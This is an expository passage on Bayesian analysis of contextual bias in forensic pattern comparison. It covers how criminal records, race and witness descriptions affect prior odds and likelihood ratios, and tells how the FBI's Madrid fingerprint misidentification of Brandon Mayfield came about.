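An examiner works with believed shares rather than true ones. Call the true shares $\alpha=P(I\mid S)$ and $\beta=P(I\mid \bar S)$, and mark the examiner's beliefs about them with an asterisk. The examiner multiplies the odds by $\alpha^*/\beta^*$ when the correct factor is $\alpha/\beta$. The ratio of the two is the bias factor:

$$\text{bias factor}=\frac{\alpha^*/\beta^*}{\alpha/\beta}$$

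If an examiner believes that 80 per cent of true sources have a record when only 40 per cent do, and correctly believes that 10 per cent of non-sources have one, the examiner's factor is 8 instead of 4. The bias factor is therefore 2, and the posterior odds are 40 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

The same mistaken belief also affects suspects without a record. The examiner thinks that only 20 per cent of true sources have a clean record, when 60 per cent do, so the bias factor for these suspects is one third and their posterior odds are 1.1 to 1 instead of 3.3 to 1. By exaggerating what a record means, the examiner becomes too suspicious of suspects who have one and not suspicious enough of those who don't.

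For a suspect with a record, the change in the odds depends only on the ratio between the share of offenders who have records and the share of other candidates who do. An examiner who believed these shares were 80 and 20 per cent would be wrong about both and still use the correct factor of 4. An examiner who correctly put the first share at 40 per cent but thought the second was 5 per cent would use a factor of 8, twice the correct one. The second error is easy to overlook because people tend to ask how many offenders have records and forget to ask about the other candidates.

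If background information biases the comparison enough to double the odds, the probability changes more when the print is weak. Doubling odds of 20 to 1 raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98. With a poorer print whose likelihood ratio was 50, the correct posterior odds for a suspect with a record would be 1 to 1, and the same bias factor would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.67.

Whether the mistaken examiner would do better to ignore the record depends on the suspect. For a suspect with a record, the correct odds are 20 to 1. The mistaken belief gives 40 to 1, twice the correct odds, and ignoring the record gives 5 to 1, a quarter of them, so the mistaken belief comes closer. For a suspect without a record, ignoring that fact comes closer, because it gives odds 1.5 times too high, while the mistaken belief gives odds three times too low. Cuellar and colleagues argue for withholding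 criminal history when the examiner's belief about it is far enough from the truth. For a suspect with a record, that means a bias factor above 4, which would require the examiner to believe the shares were something like 80 and 4 per cent.

### A suspect's race

When a fact has no bearing on the source, any factor other than 1 makes the odds less accurate. In an example from Cuellar and colleagues, a supervisor tells the analyst that the suspect is Black. Black people make up the same share $p$ of the true sources and of the other candidates, so the correct factor is 1. But the analyst believes that they are twice as common among true sources, with $\alpha^*=2p$ and $\beta^*=p$. The analyst's factor is therefore 2, and so is the bias factor. With the print from the running example, a Black suspect's posterior odds become 10 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

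For a suspect who is not Black, the analyst's factor is

$$\frac{1-\alpha^*}{1-\beta^*}=\frac{1-2p}{1-p}=2-\frac{1}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 0.15, this factor is 0.82 and the posterior odds drop to 4.1 to 1. If $p$ is 0.4, the factor is one third and the odds drop to 1.7 to 1. At $p=0.5$ the analyst would have to believe that every true source was Black, so the example assumes a smaller share. Because of a false belief about race, the analyst can assign odds of 10 to 1 to one suspect and 1.7 to 1 to another, even though their prints are equally good and the true odds for both are 5 to 1.

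An analyst can hold such a belief without being hostile to anyone. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that it could come from having seen too few cases, never learning the true source, or exaggerated news coverage. They add that the bias would remain even if the true shares differed between the groups, but this holds only if the analyst's beliefs also differ from the true shares. An analyst who knew the shares exactly would have a bias factor of 1, and the objection to using the suspect's race would then be moral and legal rather than statistical.

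### When the examiner learns several facts

Cuellar and colleagues' model does not imply that bias will keep increasing as examiners receive more task-irrelevant facts, although they also claim it will because nothing in the process corrects it. If the facts are independent of one another given who left the print, their bias factors multiply, so three facts that each have a bias factor of 2 make the odds eight times too high. But a bias factor can also be less than 1, which reduces the product.

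Suppose the suspect has a steady job, like 60 per cent of true sources and 80 per cent of the other candidates. The correct factor is 0.75. The examiner thinks that burglars hardly ever have jobs, and puts the share among true sources at 30 per cent, which gives a factor of 0.375 and a bias factor of one half. This cancels the bias factor of 2 for the record. The correct posterior odds are

$$\frac{1}{200}\times 4\times 0.75\times 1{,}000=15$$

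and the examiner, using 8 and 0.375, also gets 15.

The bias keeps growing in one direction only if the errors point the same way. They may well do so in practice, because a police file mostly contains reasons for suspicion. If examiners generally overrate such reasons, each new page will push the odds further up. This claim about files and examiners needs its own evidence.

Errors in random directions would also be harmful. If an examiner misjudges ten facts by a factor of 2 each, too high or too low with equal chance, the errors will partly cancel, but the final odds will typically still be off by a factor of about nine. More facts therefore tend to mean larger errors, even if nobody can predict whether the errors will help or hurt the suspect.

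### Learning from convictions

Examiners seldom learn whether they were right, so a false belief about the shares can go uncorrected. Spinney (2025), in *Forensic science's identity crisis*, observes that knowing about a suspect's past can help or mislead an investigator, and that it is hard to tell which when nobody knows the truth.

The verdict is the closest thing an examiner gets to feedback. Cuellar and colleagues describe what happens when an examiner attributes a print to a suspect, testifies, and then takes the conviction as proof that the attribution was right. But the jury may have convicted because of the testimony. If the suspect's criminal record swayed the examiner, the examiner now counts one more person with a record as a true source, and the next suspect with a record seems a little more likely to be the source. The same thing can happen with race.

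Cuellar and colleagues simulated this process. Their simulated analyst started with a strong belief that around 60 per cent of true sources had a criminal history. They represented this belief with a beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over all the possible values of a share. In one run, the analyst learned from 100 suspects whom juries had correctly convicted. In the other, some of the 100 convicted suspects were innocent, and the wrongful convictions were skewed by criminal history. The analyst's belief moved towards the truth in both runs, but much more slowly in the second. The simulation illustrates the mechanism, but it can't show how strong the effect is among real examiners, because its inputs are assumptions.

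A rough calculation suggests that wrongful convictions alone may not slow the analyst's learning much. Suppose 40 per cent of offenders have a record, but the analyst believes the share is 60 per cent, as firmly as if that figure came from 100 earlier cases. After 100 correct convictions, 40 of them of people with a record, the analyst's estimate falls to 50 per cent. Cuellar and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6 per cent of convicted people are innocent. If 6 of the 100 were innocent and all 6 had records, the analyst's estimate would fall to about 52 per cent instead. For it to stay as high as 56 per cent, about 20 of the 100 would have to be innocent, all with records.

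The more serious problem may be that the police are more likely to catch sources who have a record, because they search databases of fingerprints from people they have arrested before. Suppose 400 of 1,000 true sources have a record. If the police find 60 per cent of those 400 and 10 per cent of the other 600, they will find 240 people with a record and 60 without. An examiner who remembers these 300 cases perfectly, with no wrongful convictions among them, will conclude that 80 per cent of true sources have a record, when only 40 per cent do. This is the false belief that doubled the odds in the earlier example, and more experience of the same kind would strengthen it.

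An examiner can learn from convictions how many convicted people have records, but the factor also depends on how common records are among people who could have left the print and did not. Most of those people never appear in a case file, so convictions are no guide to that share.

### How well anyone knows the shares

An examiner might hope to look up the shares instead of relying on memory. Criminologists have good statistics on reoffending, and Redmayne (2003) concludes from them in *The Relevance of Bad Character* that people with previous convictions are much more likely to offend than people without. He also questions the legal rule that normally keeps such convictions out of a trial. By that reasoning, a criminal record should raise the prior odds considerably.

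Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, argue that statistics about who commits a type of crime cannot show that a defendant committed a particular one. In the calculation they criticise, people with previous convictions commit 80 per cent of the burglaries in an area and make up 1 per cent of the population, so learning that a suspect has a conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by 80. They reply that the 80 per cent describes burglaries in general, and the trial is about one burglary. The general figure would apply only if the share were the same for every kind of burglary or if this burglary were typical.

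In their illustration, there are four equally common kinds of burglary. The share of offenders with previous convictions is 40 per cent for daytime burglaries in wealthy areas, 70 per cent for night-time burglaries in wealthy areas, 90 per cent for daytime burglaries in poor areas and 95 per cent for night-time burglaries in poor areas. The average is about 74 per cent, so the general factor is 74. But if the burglary took place in a wealthy area during the day, the factor is 40. They say we cannot assess the factor without knowing which kind of burglary it was, because the share of such offenders with a record is "effectively unknown".

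This is a good argument for caution about the number, but it does not show that the record is irrelevant. Every factor in the illustration is between 40 and 95, and even the lowest would be powerful evidence. Somebody who knew only that a burglary had taken place could use the average of 74 and be right on average across burglaries. Di Bello and colleagues compare this to testimony from an eyewitness whose distance and lighting are unknown, and think averaging over the possibilities is wrong there too. But a court that has no idea how good the light was usually gives the testimony less weight and tries to find out more, rather than ignoring it.

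For the fingerprint examiner, the share of other candidates with a previous conviction is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the 1 per cent figure is for the whole population and the other candidates are only the people who could have touched this cash register. The table uses the lowest and highest shares of offenders from the illustration and two possible shares for the other candidates, with the print from the running example and neutral prior odds of 1 to 200.

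| True sources with a record | Other candidates with a record | Factor | Conditioned prior odds | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 40 | 1 to 5 | 200 to 1 |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 1 to 2.1 | 475 to 1 |
| 40% | 10% | 4 | 1 to 50 | 20 to 1 |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 1 to 21 | 47.5 to 1 |

Raising the share among offenders from 40 to 95 per cent multiplies the odds by a little more than 2, while lowering the share among the other candidates from 10 to 1 per cent multiplies them by 10. But an examiner has no way to find out how many of a shop's customers have been in trouble with the police.

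Published statistics on offenders describe people who commit burglaries, but the examiner needs to know about people who leave prints. Suppose that 70 per cent of burglars and 10 per cent of customers have a record, and that burglars leave half of the prints the police collect from cash registers and customers leave the other half. The share of true sources with a record is then 40 per cent, halfway between the two. Learning that a suspect has a record therefore raises the odds that they committed the burglary by a factor of 7, but the odds that they left the print by a factor of only 4. If burglars wore gloves more often and left only one print in ten, the share would be 16 per cent and the factor for the print would be 1.6. An examiner who used the burglary factor of 7 in that case would have a bias factor of more than 4, even though the statistics were accurate.

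## Which background information an examiner needs

An examiner can compare two prints without knowing what share of burglars have criminal records, because that share affects only the prior odds. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015) recommends that examiners rely only on information that helps them judge how probable the features are under each proposition, and that laboratories keep everything else from them.

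### The formal test

William Thompson, who studies how people judge scientific evidence, was the Commission document's main author. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, Thompson (2023) writes the test in symbols, where $H$ is the source proposition, $A$ is its rival, $E$ is the features, and $CI$ is contextual information, written as $I$ in the earlier formulas.

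$$CI \text{ is task-relevant if } p(E\mid H)\neq p(E\mid H,CI)\ \text{ or }\ p(E\mid A)\neq p(E\mid A,CI)$$

$$CI \text{ is task-irrelevant if } p(E\mid H)=p(E\mid H,CI)\ \text{ and }\ p(E\mid A)=p(E\mid A,CI)$$

The examiner has to check both propositions because information can change the probability of the findings under one and not the other. Suppose police seize a suspect's shoe six months after a burglar left a shoe print. If the suspect's shoe made the print, six months of wear explain differences between the two. If a stranger's shoe made it, there was no reason to expect a close resemblance, so the wear explains very little. A witness's description of the offender affects the other probability. If the suspect left the blood at the scene, it has the suspect's DNA profile whatever the witness saw. But if someone else left it, the description is evidence of which group that person belonged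 to, and some groups carry the profile more often than others. An examiner who considered only $H$ would class the description as irrelevant.

Information that passes the test for irrelevance is conditionally independent of the features. Kaye (2015) explains in *Blinding Forensic Analysts to Task-irrelevant Information* that once you know which proposition is true, such information adds nothing to what you know about the features. Kaye's example is a credible report that the suspect was near the scene just after the crime. If the suspect left the DNA, the profiles agree with or without the report, and if another person left it, the suspect's whereabouts have no effect on that person's genes.

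The criminal record in the fingerprint case meets the same condition. The table divides the 201,000 imaginary investigations by whether the suspect has a record.

| Suspects | Suspect left the print | Of these, features match | Someone else left it | Of these, features match | Likelihood ratio | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a record | 400 | 400 | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 to 50 |
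| Without a record | 600 | 600 | 180,000 | 180 | 1,000 | 1 to 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1 to 200 |

The likelihood ratio is the same in every row, but the prior odds are six times higher for suspects with a record than for those without.

The word "conditionally" is needed because a record does make a match more likely overall. The features match in 420 of the 20,400 cases where the suspect has a record, or 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent of all cases. The difference arises entirely because suspects with records are more often the source. An examiner who notices over a career that people with records match more often is right, but that is no reason to see more agreement in the next pair of prints.

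### Applying the test

The first three rows of the next table are Thompson's examples of relevant information for examiners who compare patterns. The other rows list information that Thompson, the Commission or both consider irrelevant.

| Background information | Probability of the features if the suspect is the source | Probability if someone else is | Task-relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The print was on a curved surface | Changes, because the curve distorts the ridges | May change, because distortion can create a resemblance | Yes |
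| Police collected the shoe six months after the shoe print | Changes, because of the extra wear | Hardly changes | Yes |
| The writer of a signature may have been drunk | Changes, because a genuine signature may be shaky | May change, because a drunk forger's may be too | Yes |
| The suspect has a criminal record | Same | Same | No |
| The suspect confessed | Same | Same | No |
| The suspect has an alibi | Same | Same | No |
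| DNA from the scene matches the suspect | Same | Same | No |
| The police believe the suspect is guilty | Same | Same | No |

Withholding relevant information can do serious harm. For example, a latent print from a bottle may have ridges spaced more widely than those in the suspect's reference print. Suppose the suspect's finger would leave features like these 50 per cent of the time on a bottle and 2 per cent of the time on a flat surface, while another person's finger would leave them 0.05 per cent of the time on either. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000 for an examiner who knows about the bottle and 40 for one who assumes a flat surface. With prior odds of 1 to 200, knowing about the bottle changes the posterior odds from 5 to 1 against the suspect being the source to 5 to 1 in favour.

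A DNA match or a confession is "irrelevant" only to the comparison, and either may be much stronger evidence than the print. The Commission treats even another fingerprint as irrelevant in this sense. If a colleague has already identified the suspect as the source of a print on a different item from the scene, the examiner might infer that someone who touched one item probably touched the other. That inference may well be right, but it takes no skill in comparing prints, and a juror can make it just as well.

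*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (Kaye, 2015) argues that examiners shouldn't use a confession, even though it would often help them reach the right answer. Kaye's reason is that in court the judge or jury must reach the answer, and they can't weigh a mixture of science and other information without knowing how much of it is science. Mixing the two also makes it hard to find out whether a forensic method works. Kaye had cited a study of how well microscopic hair comparisons agreed with DNA tests as evidence that the comparisons have some value. But the hair examiners had not been shielded from irrelevant information, so some of their success may have come from knowing about the cases.

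The Commission's main text also gives a stricter definition, which covers only information "necessary" for drawing conclusions from the physical evidence. Kaye noticed that this conflicts with the formal test. Suppose the police have a video of somebody who looks like the suspect leaving a smudged fingerprint. An examiner can compare the prints without the video, so it is not necessary. But it is relevant under the formal test, because seeing how the finger moved could help to explain the distortion. Elsewhere, the Commission counts information as relevant if it merely "helps", so the formal test is the better guide to what it meant.

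The video is also extremely biasing, and Kaye points out that the Commission took no position on information that is both relevant and biasing. In this case, a colleague could watch the video and tell the examiner only that the finger slid about a centimetre to the left. A confession can also contain a relevant detail like that alongside the irrelevant admission, so whoever sorts the case file has to go through it fact by fact rather than document by document.

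### How the answer depends on the task

The Commission divides forensic work into three phases. First, someone surveys the scene and decides what to collect and which tests to run. An analyst then examines and compares particular items. Finally, someone may help police and lawyers understand what the findings mean together. A witness's account of where the burglar went can help people decide where to look for prints and later interpret the results, but it should not influence the comparison of the ridges.

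According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a toxicologist testing a specimen in a suspected medical murder does not need to know who had access to the patient, though the lead investigator does.

Someone in a laboratory has to know enough about the case to ask the right question. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) cites cases, collected by the forensic scientists Keith Inman and Norah Rudin, in which laboratories misunderstood the circumstances and ran tests that were useless or even harmful to the investigation. Laboratories can give the job of framing the question to a person who does not do the comparison.

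The same information can be relevant to one step of an examination and irrelevant to another. Kaye describes a gun with a faint trace of DNA on it, where some of the peaks in the test results are so small that analysts disagree about whether they are real. If the peaks are in the same places as the suspect's, an analyst may feel that the suspect's profile helps to show whether they are real. Kaye argues that the profile is irrelevant under the formal test, partly because, if someone else's DNA is on the gun, the probability of agreement has nothing to do with the suspect's reported profile. That reason seems wrong, since a stranger is more likely to agree with a common profile than with a rare one. The Commission takes a simpler approach, treating the suspect's profile as irrelevant to working out which genes are in the crime-scene sample but necessary for deciding whether the suspect could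 have contributed to it.

Critics see this dependence on the task as a weakness. Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, called the Commission's definition a "bright-line standard". In *Reply*, Curley and colleagues answered that relevance is not black and white, because it changes with the phase of the work, and that the subcommittee behind the definition had not been unanimous. Both sides have a point. The test gives a definite answer once the task and the propositions are fixed, and a different answer when either changes. (Whether a test based only on probabilities gives the right answer for every causal structure is a further dispute, which depends on how the fact-finder reasons.)

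The Commission wanted the committees that write American forensic standards to list what is relevant to each common task, so that examiners would not have to decide for themselves. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) surveyed 183 analysts from several disciplines and compared their views with the Commission's definition of relevance. The analysts generally did not think they needed information about the suspect or the victim. This suggests that the Commission's definition is close to what many analysts already believe, although an analyst who considers a fact unnecessary may still see it in the file.

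### Who left the trace, and how

The information an examiner needs depends as much on the propositions as on the task. *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US* (Evett, Berger and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes propositions at the offence, activity, source and sub-source levels. A sub-source question might be whether some DNA came from the suspect, and a source question whether the semen did. The Commission's example of an activity-level question is whether a bloodstain came from a violent impact, a severed artery or a cough. To answer that, an analyst may need to know where the blood was, which would not help in deciding whose blood it was.

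Suppose everyone accepts that the suspect left a print on the inside edge of the cash drawer. The expert has to compare two activities that could have left it, emptying the drawer during the burglary and some innocent contact. Say a burglar leaves a print there 30 per cent of the time and a paying customer 0.3 per cent of the time. If the suspect was only ever a customer, the likelihood ratio for a print in that position is 100. If the suspect used to work in the shop and opened the drawer every day, innocent contact might also leave a print there 30 per cent of the time, and the ratio would be 1.

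A suspect's old job has no effect on the shape of the ridges in a fingerprint, so it is task-irrelevant for an examiner asked who left the print, but it can be the most important fact in the case for an expert asked how the print got there. Similarly, Alan Beaman's claim that he had often used the clock radio was relevant to how a print got there but not to whose it was.

### A witness who saw the offender

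Evett and colleagues give an example of a fact that looks like ordinary detective work but belongs in the likelihood ratio. A DNA profile from the scene matches the suspect's, and a credible eyewitness says the offender was of a particular ethnic appearance. The genetic variants in a profile are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so the description affects how likely it is that someone other than the suspect would have the same profile.

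They give no figures, so suppose that the offender left blood at the scene and that 201 people could have done it, the suspect and 200 others. Forty of the others belong to a minority in which 1 person in 250 has the profile. The other 160 belong to the majority, in which 1 person in 4,000 has it. The expected number of matches among the 200 is

$$\frac{40}{250}+\frac{160}{4{,}000}=0.16+0.04=0.2$$

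This is an average of 1 in 1,000. Without a witness, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000 and the posterior odds are 5 to 1, as they were for the fingerprint. Now suppose a witness describes the offender and nobody doubts the description.

| Witness's description | Other people it fits | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1 to 200 | 1,000 | 5 to 1 |
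| Minority, and the suspect fits | 40 | 1 to 40 | 250 | 6.25 to 1 |
| Majority, and the suspect fits | 160 | 1 to 160 | 4,000 | 25 to 1 |

In the second row, the description makes the prior odds five times higher and the likelihood ratio four times lower. The net effect is small because most of the people who might share the profile belong to the minority anyway. An examiner who didn't know about the witness would report a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A jury that had heard the witness would multiply this by prior odds of 1 to 40 and get 25 to 1, which is four times too high. If the suspect were from the majority and the examiner still didn't know about the witness, the result would be 6.25 to 1, which is four times too low.

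The description therefore affects both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio without being double counted. It reduces the number of people who could have left the blood, which affects the prior odds, and changes how common the profile is among those who remain, which affects the likelihood ratio. Counting a criminal record in both places was an error because the record had no effect on the features.

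The examiner judges rarity within the relevant population, which consists of the people who could have left the trace if the suspect did not. Brümmer and de Villiers distinguish it from the suspect's population. In their example, a thief steals a device that teaches foreigners the local language, and the device later turns out to hold a recording of the thief's voice. Everyone agrees that the thief was not a native speaker, but it could have been a man or a woman. The suspect is a man who refuses to say whether he is a native speaker. The thief's population is therefore non-native speakers of both sexes, and the suspect's is men, whether native speakers or not. If the two populations did not overlap, the suspect could not be the thief, and nobody would need to compare the voices.

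If the suspect is innocent, the blood came from one of the other 200 people, and the suspect's ancestry gives no information about which one. For this reason, a fact about the suspect alone usually leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, though there are exceptions. Without a witness, the correct ratio for a suspect from the majority is 1,000, but using the profile's frequency in the suspect's own ethnic group would give 4,000.

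One exception is the suspect's family, which an examiner needs to know about when comparing Y chromosomes. A man inherits his Y chromosome from his father almost unchanged, and *How convincing is a matching Y-chromosome profile?* suggests telling a court that all the men who share the suspect's profile are relatives in the male line, probably fewer than 20 in the whole population. But if four of the other 200 possible sources are his brothers and cousins in the male line, and all four share the profile, at least 4 in 200 would match. The likelihood ratio could then be no higher than 50, and the posterior odds that he is the source no better than 1 to 4.

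The suspect's life also matters when the police find the trace on the suspect instead of at the scene. Suppose that glass on a suspect's jacket matches a broken window, and that glass from that window would always match. If 1 person in 500 has matching glass on their clothes by chance, the likelihood ratio is 500. If the suspect is a glazier, and 1 glazier in 5 has matching glass on their clothes by chance, the ratio is 5.

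The suspect's group can also matter when the frequencies are uncertain. Brümmer and de Villiers note that the suspect's profile is new data about how common that profile is, and that an analyst may need to know the suspect's subgroup to use this data properly.

After choosing the right population, an examiner needs data about it. *Evaluating DNA Mixtures with Contributors from Different Populations Using Probabilistic Genotyping* warns that frequencies from an unrepresentative sample can make a profile seem rarer than it is. Aitken would prefer a random sample of possible sources but accepts that examiners usually have to use whatever collection is available, and considers this sound if the collection was assembled in a way unrelated to the case. Evett and colleagues describe an examiner who wants to know what people like the suspect had on their clothes in one district at one time, but has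 only an earlier survey of a slightly different social group in another district. They think the forensic scientist should judge whether the survey is close enough, and therefore needs to know when and where the police made the arrest.

Because the ratio depends on choices like these, Evett and colleagues want scientists to state the circumstances they assumed and to warn that they must revisit the evaluation if those circumstances change. The same applies to the alternative proposition, since scientists often have to guess early in a case what the defence will be.

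In the DNA example, suppose the examiner uses the witness's description and reports a ratio of 250 without mentioning the description. The jury then decides the witness is unreliable and goes back to prior odds of 1 to 200. It would arrive at odds of 1.25 to 1, but the correct odds without the witness are 5 to 1. If the examiner had told the jury about the assumption, it could have asked for a ratio calculated without it.

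The jury may also only partly believe the witness. If the witness would give this description for 90 per cent of minority offenders and 10 per cent of majority offenders, the likelihood ratio is about 350, the prior odds are about 1 to 58 and the posterior odds are about 6 to 1. The jury has to judge the witness's reliability, so the examiner would do better to report two ratios, 1,000 if the description is worthless and 250 if it is certainly right.

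## How background information changes the features an examiner sees

A suspect's criminal record leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged only if the examiner would mark the same features in the trace without knowing about it. Marking takes judgement, because a smudge in a latent print can hide whether a ridge ends or continues. An examiner who settles this by looking at the suspect's print is marking a feature of that print as if it were visible in the trace. The likelihood ratio is then wrong, so the posterior odds will be wrong even if the prior odds stay at 1 to 200.

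### Filling in the trace from the suspect's print

Cuellar and colleagues call this imputation bias, after the statistical practice of imputation, which fills gaps in a data set with predicted values. To see where it enters, split the features $E$ into those of the trace, $T$, and those of the reference print, $R$. The likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{P(E\mid S,I)}{P(E\mid \bar S,I)}=\frac{P(T\mid R,S,I)}{P(T\mid R,\bar S,I)}\times\frac{P(R\mid S,I)}{P(R\mid \bar S,I)}$$

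The last factor is 1 for information like a criminal record, because the suspect's finger looks the same whether or not it touched the cash register. The result then depends on how probable the trace is under each proposition, given the suspect's print. An examiner who fills in features of the trace replaces $T$ with something closer to $R$.

In one example, a print has six positions, each of which either has a minutia (1) or does not (0). Three positions in the trace are too blurred to read, and the examiner copies their values from the suspect's print.

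| Position | Suspect's print | Trace as the finger left it | Trace as the examiner can see it | Trace after filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with the suspect | | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Likelihood ratio | | 0.42 | 0.65 | 3.8 |

The last row is added to their example. It assumes that each position agrees 90 per cent of the time if the suspect is the source and 50 per cent of the time if someone else is. An agreement then multiplies the ratio by 1.8 and a disagreement multiplies it by 0.2. The visible part of the trace is weak evidence against the suspect being the source, and filling in turns it into weak evidence that the suspect is the source.

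Only position 2 is wrong. The examiner guessed positions 1 and 4 correctly, but they should not raise the ratio either. A position copied from the suspect's print agrees with that print no matter who left the trace, so its factor should be 1. An examiner who kept track of the copying would get 0.65 again.

Cuellar and colleagues also ran a toy simulation with two prints from different fingers, each a grid of 10 by 5 positions with about 15 minutiae scattered at random. They hid 25 per cent of the trace. The complete prints shared 5 minutiae, of which the examiner could see 3. After filling in the hidden part from the suspect's print, the examiner counted 8. On the illustrative scale in their paper, three to six shared minutiae are inconclusive and seven to eleven support a common source, so filling in the hidden part changed the conclusion.

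This result is typical. Two unrelated prints of this kind share 4.5 minutiae on average, and an examiner who filled in a hidden quarter would count about 7. But the simulated examiner copies everything, which Cuellar and colleagues admit is extreme. Real examiners can leave a blurred area blank, so the effect in practice depends on how often they do.

### How a criminal record can end up in the ridges

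The simulation needs no background information beyond the suspect's print. But a criminal record can make the filling in more likely, and a small calculation shows how.

Suppose the clear part of a poor latent print has a likelihood ratio of 50. The suspect has a minutia at a spot where the latent is blurred. If the suspect left the print, there is a 90 per cent chance that the blur hides a minutia too. If somebody else did, the chance is 30 per cent, as in the simulation. An examiner who has not opened the file has posterior odds of 1 to 4 from the clear part, a probability of 0.2, and should expect a minutia under the blur with probability

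$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3=0.42$$

An examiner who knows about the record starts from 1 to 50 instead of 1 to 200, reaches even odds, and gets

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.60$$

If each examiner marks a minutia only when they think it is more likely present than absent, only the second marks this one. Agreement at that spot is three times as probable if the suspect is the source as if someone else is (0.9 divided by 0.3), so for the same pair of prints, the second examiner reports a likelihood ratio of 150 and the first reports 50.

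Each guess about the blur is reasonable, but it is a mistake to treat the guess as an observation and then use it as evidence for the belief that produced it. The record has multiplied the odds by 12 when it should have multiplied them by 4. Reporting only the likelihood ratio does not help, because the ratio already includes the error.

### The Madrid fingerprint

The best-documented case of this kind began on 11 March 2004, when terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI attributed it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and arrested him in May. About two weeks later the Spanish police identified the source as Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector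 General, traced how the laboratory made the error.

According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, the FBI examiner first marked some features of the latent print so that a computer could search for similar prints. The computer listed 20 candidates from a file of people who had been arrested, and ranked Mayfield's print fourth. When the examiner decided that the prints matched, he knew only the identification number for Mayfield's print and that it came from a left index finger.

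The examiner marked seven minutiae in the latent for the search, before he had seen Mayfield's print. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* compares those marks with his later reading. He changed three forks into ridge endings, changed one ridge ending into a fork and moved another ridge ending one ridge down. All five changes brought his reading closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's print later showed that the original reading had been right on four of the five.

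The examiner eventually charted 15 minutiae in common. Ten of them lay where Daoud's finger also has minutiae, so the two men's fingers really were alike. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General considered this degree of similarity extremely unusual, though a search through the prints of more than 47 million people is good at finding prints this similar. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and the investigators and their three consultants found little or no support for them when they looked at the latent alone. After seeing ten real resemblances, the examiner expected more and thought he saw them in the blurred parts of the latent. The Inspector General's report calls this circular reasoning, or reasoning "backward" from the known print.

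The examiners also relied on pores and other tiny details. The unit chief, who reviewed the comparison, found one pair of dots between the ridges "very persuasive". The dots appear in a rolled print the Army took of Mayfield's finger, but not in a flat print of the same finger from the same day. None of these details matched Daoud's fingerprints.

Cuellar and colleagues' model covers only the gaps in a trace. The FBI examiners also discounted features they could see. The upper left of the latent had clear features that did not fit Mayfield, which they attributed to a second touch, perhaps by another person. Two minutiae were 1.52 millimetres apart in the latent and 1.09 in Mayfield's print, and the first examiner put such differences down to slipping or twisting. The equivalent in the six-position example would be to dismiss position 6 as distortion, which would raise the likelihood ratio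 from 3.8 to 19 with no new agreement. Examiners do have to allow for distortion, since no two impressions of a finger are identical. In this case, they went wrong by accepting faint resemblances as real while explaining away differences that were no fainter.

Cuellar and colleagues list Mayfield's religion among the causes of the error, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the laboratory did not know he was a Muslim when it made the identification. By 13 April, when the Spanish police reported that their own comparison had been negative, the examiners had learned this and also that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The unit chief admitted that the laboratory might have reconsidered more sceptically if the suspect had not had this background. So facts about Mayfield did not create the false minutiae, but they probably helped them go uncorrected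 for another five weeks. Xu and Vinci (2023) report in *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* that the government later paid him $2 million. Psychologists have since used the case as a false context in an experiment on examiners.

### What the second examiner knew

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. The unit chief chose a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience. The examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and he agreed with it.

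After the error, the FBI convened a panel of outside fingerprint experts, which concluded that this knowledge had "tainted" the verification. (Xu and Vinci credit the word to the Inspector General.) The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the procedure had biased the second examiner. He had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning, but he had waited for the original ink prints before deciding, and he did not depend on the first examiner for work or promotion. The unit chief, however, admitted that his high regard for both colleagues had biased his own review, in which he went over their results without doing a full examination.

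The investigators also gave weight to the fact that a court-appointed expert, who had no FBI colleagues pressuring him to agree, made the same mistake. This shows that workplace pressure was not necessary for the error. It is weaker evidence about the effect of knowing the answer, because the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification and he knew what it was. He had at first been unsure whether the upper left of the latent was a separate touch. After failing to find its features in Mayfield's prints, he concluded that that area might have come from another finger or another person.

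The FBI unit chief said that his unit had made thousands of identifications since he took the post in 2001, and that he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier. The lack of disputes could mean that the first examiners were careful, or that the verifiers saw what they expected to see. Two other examiners who looked informally at the Mayfield comparison noticed differences as well as similarities, but both stopped for lack of time.

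### How often examiners change their markings

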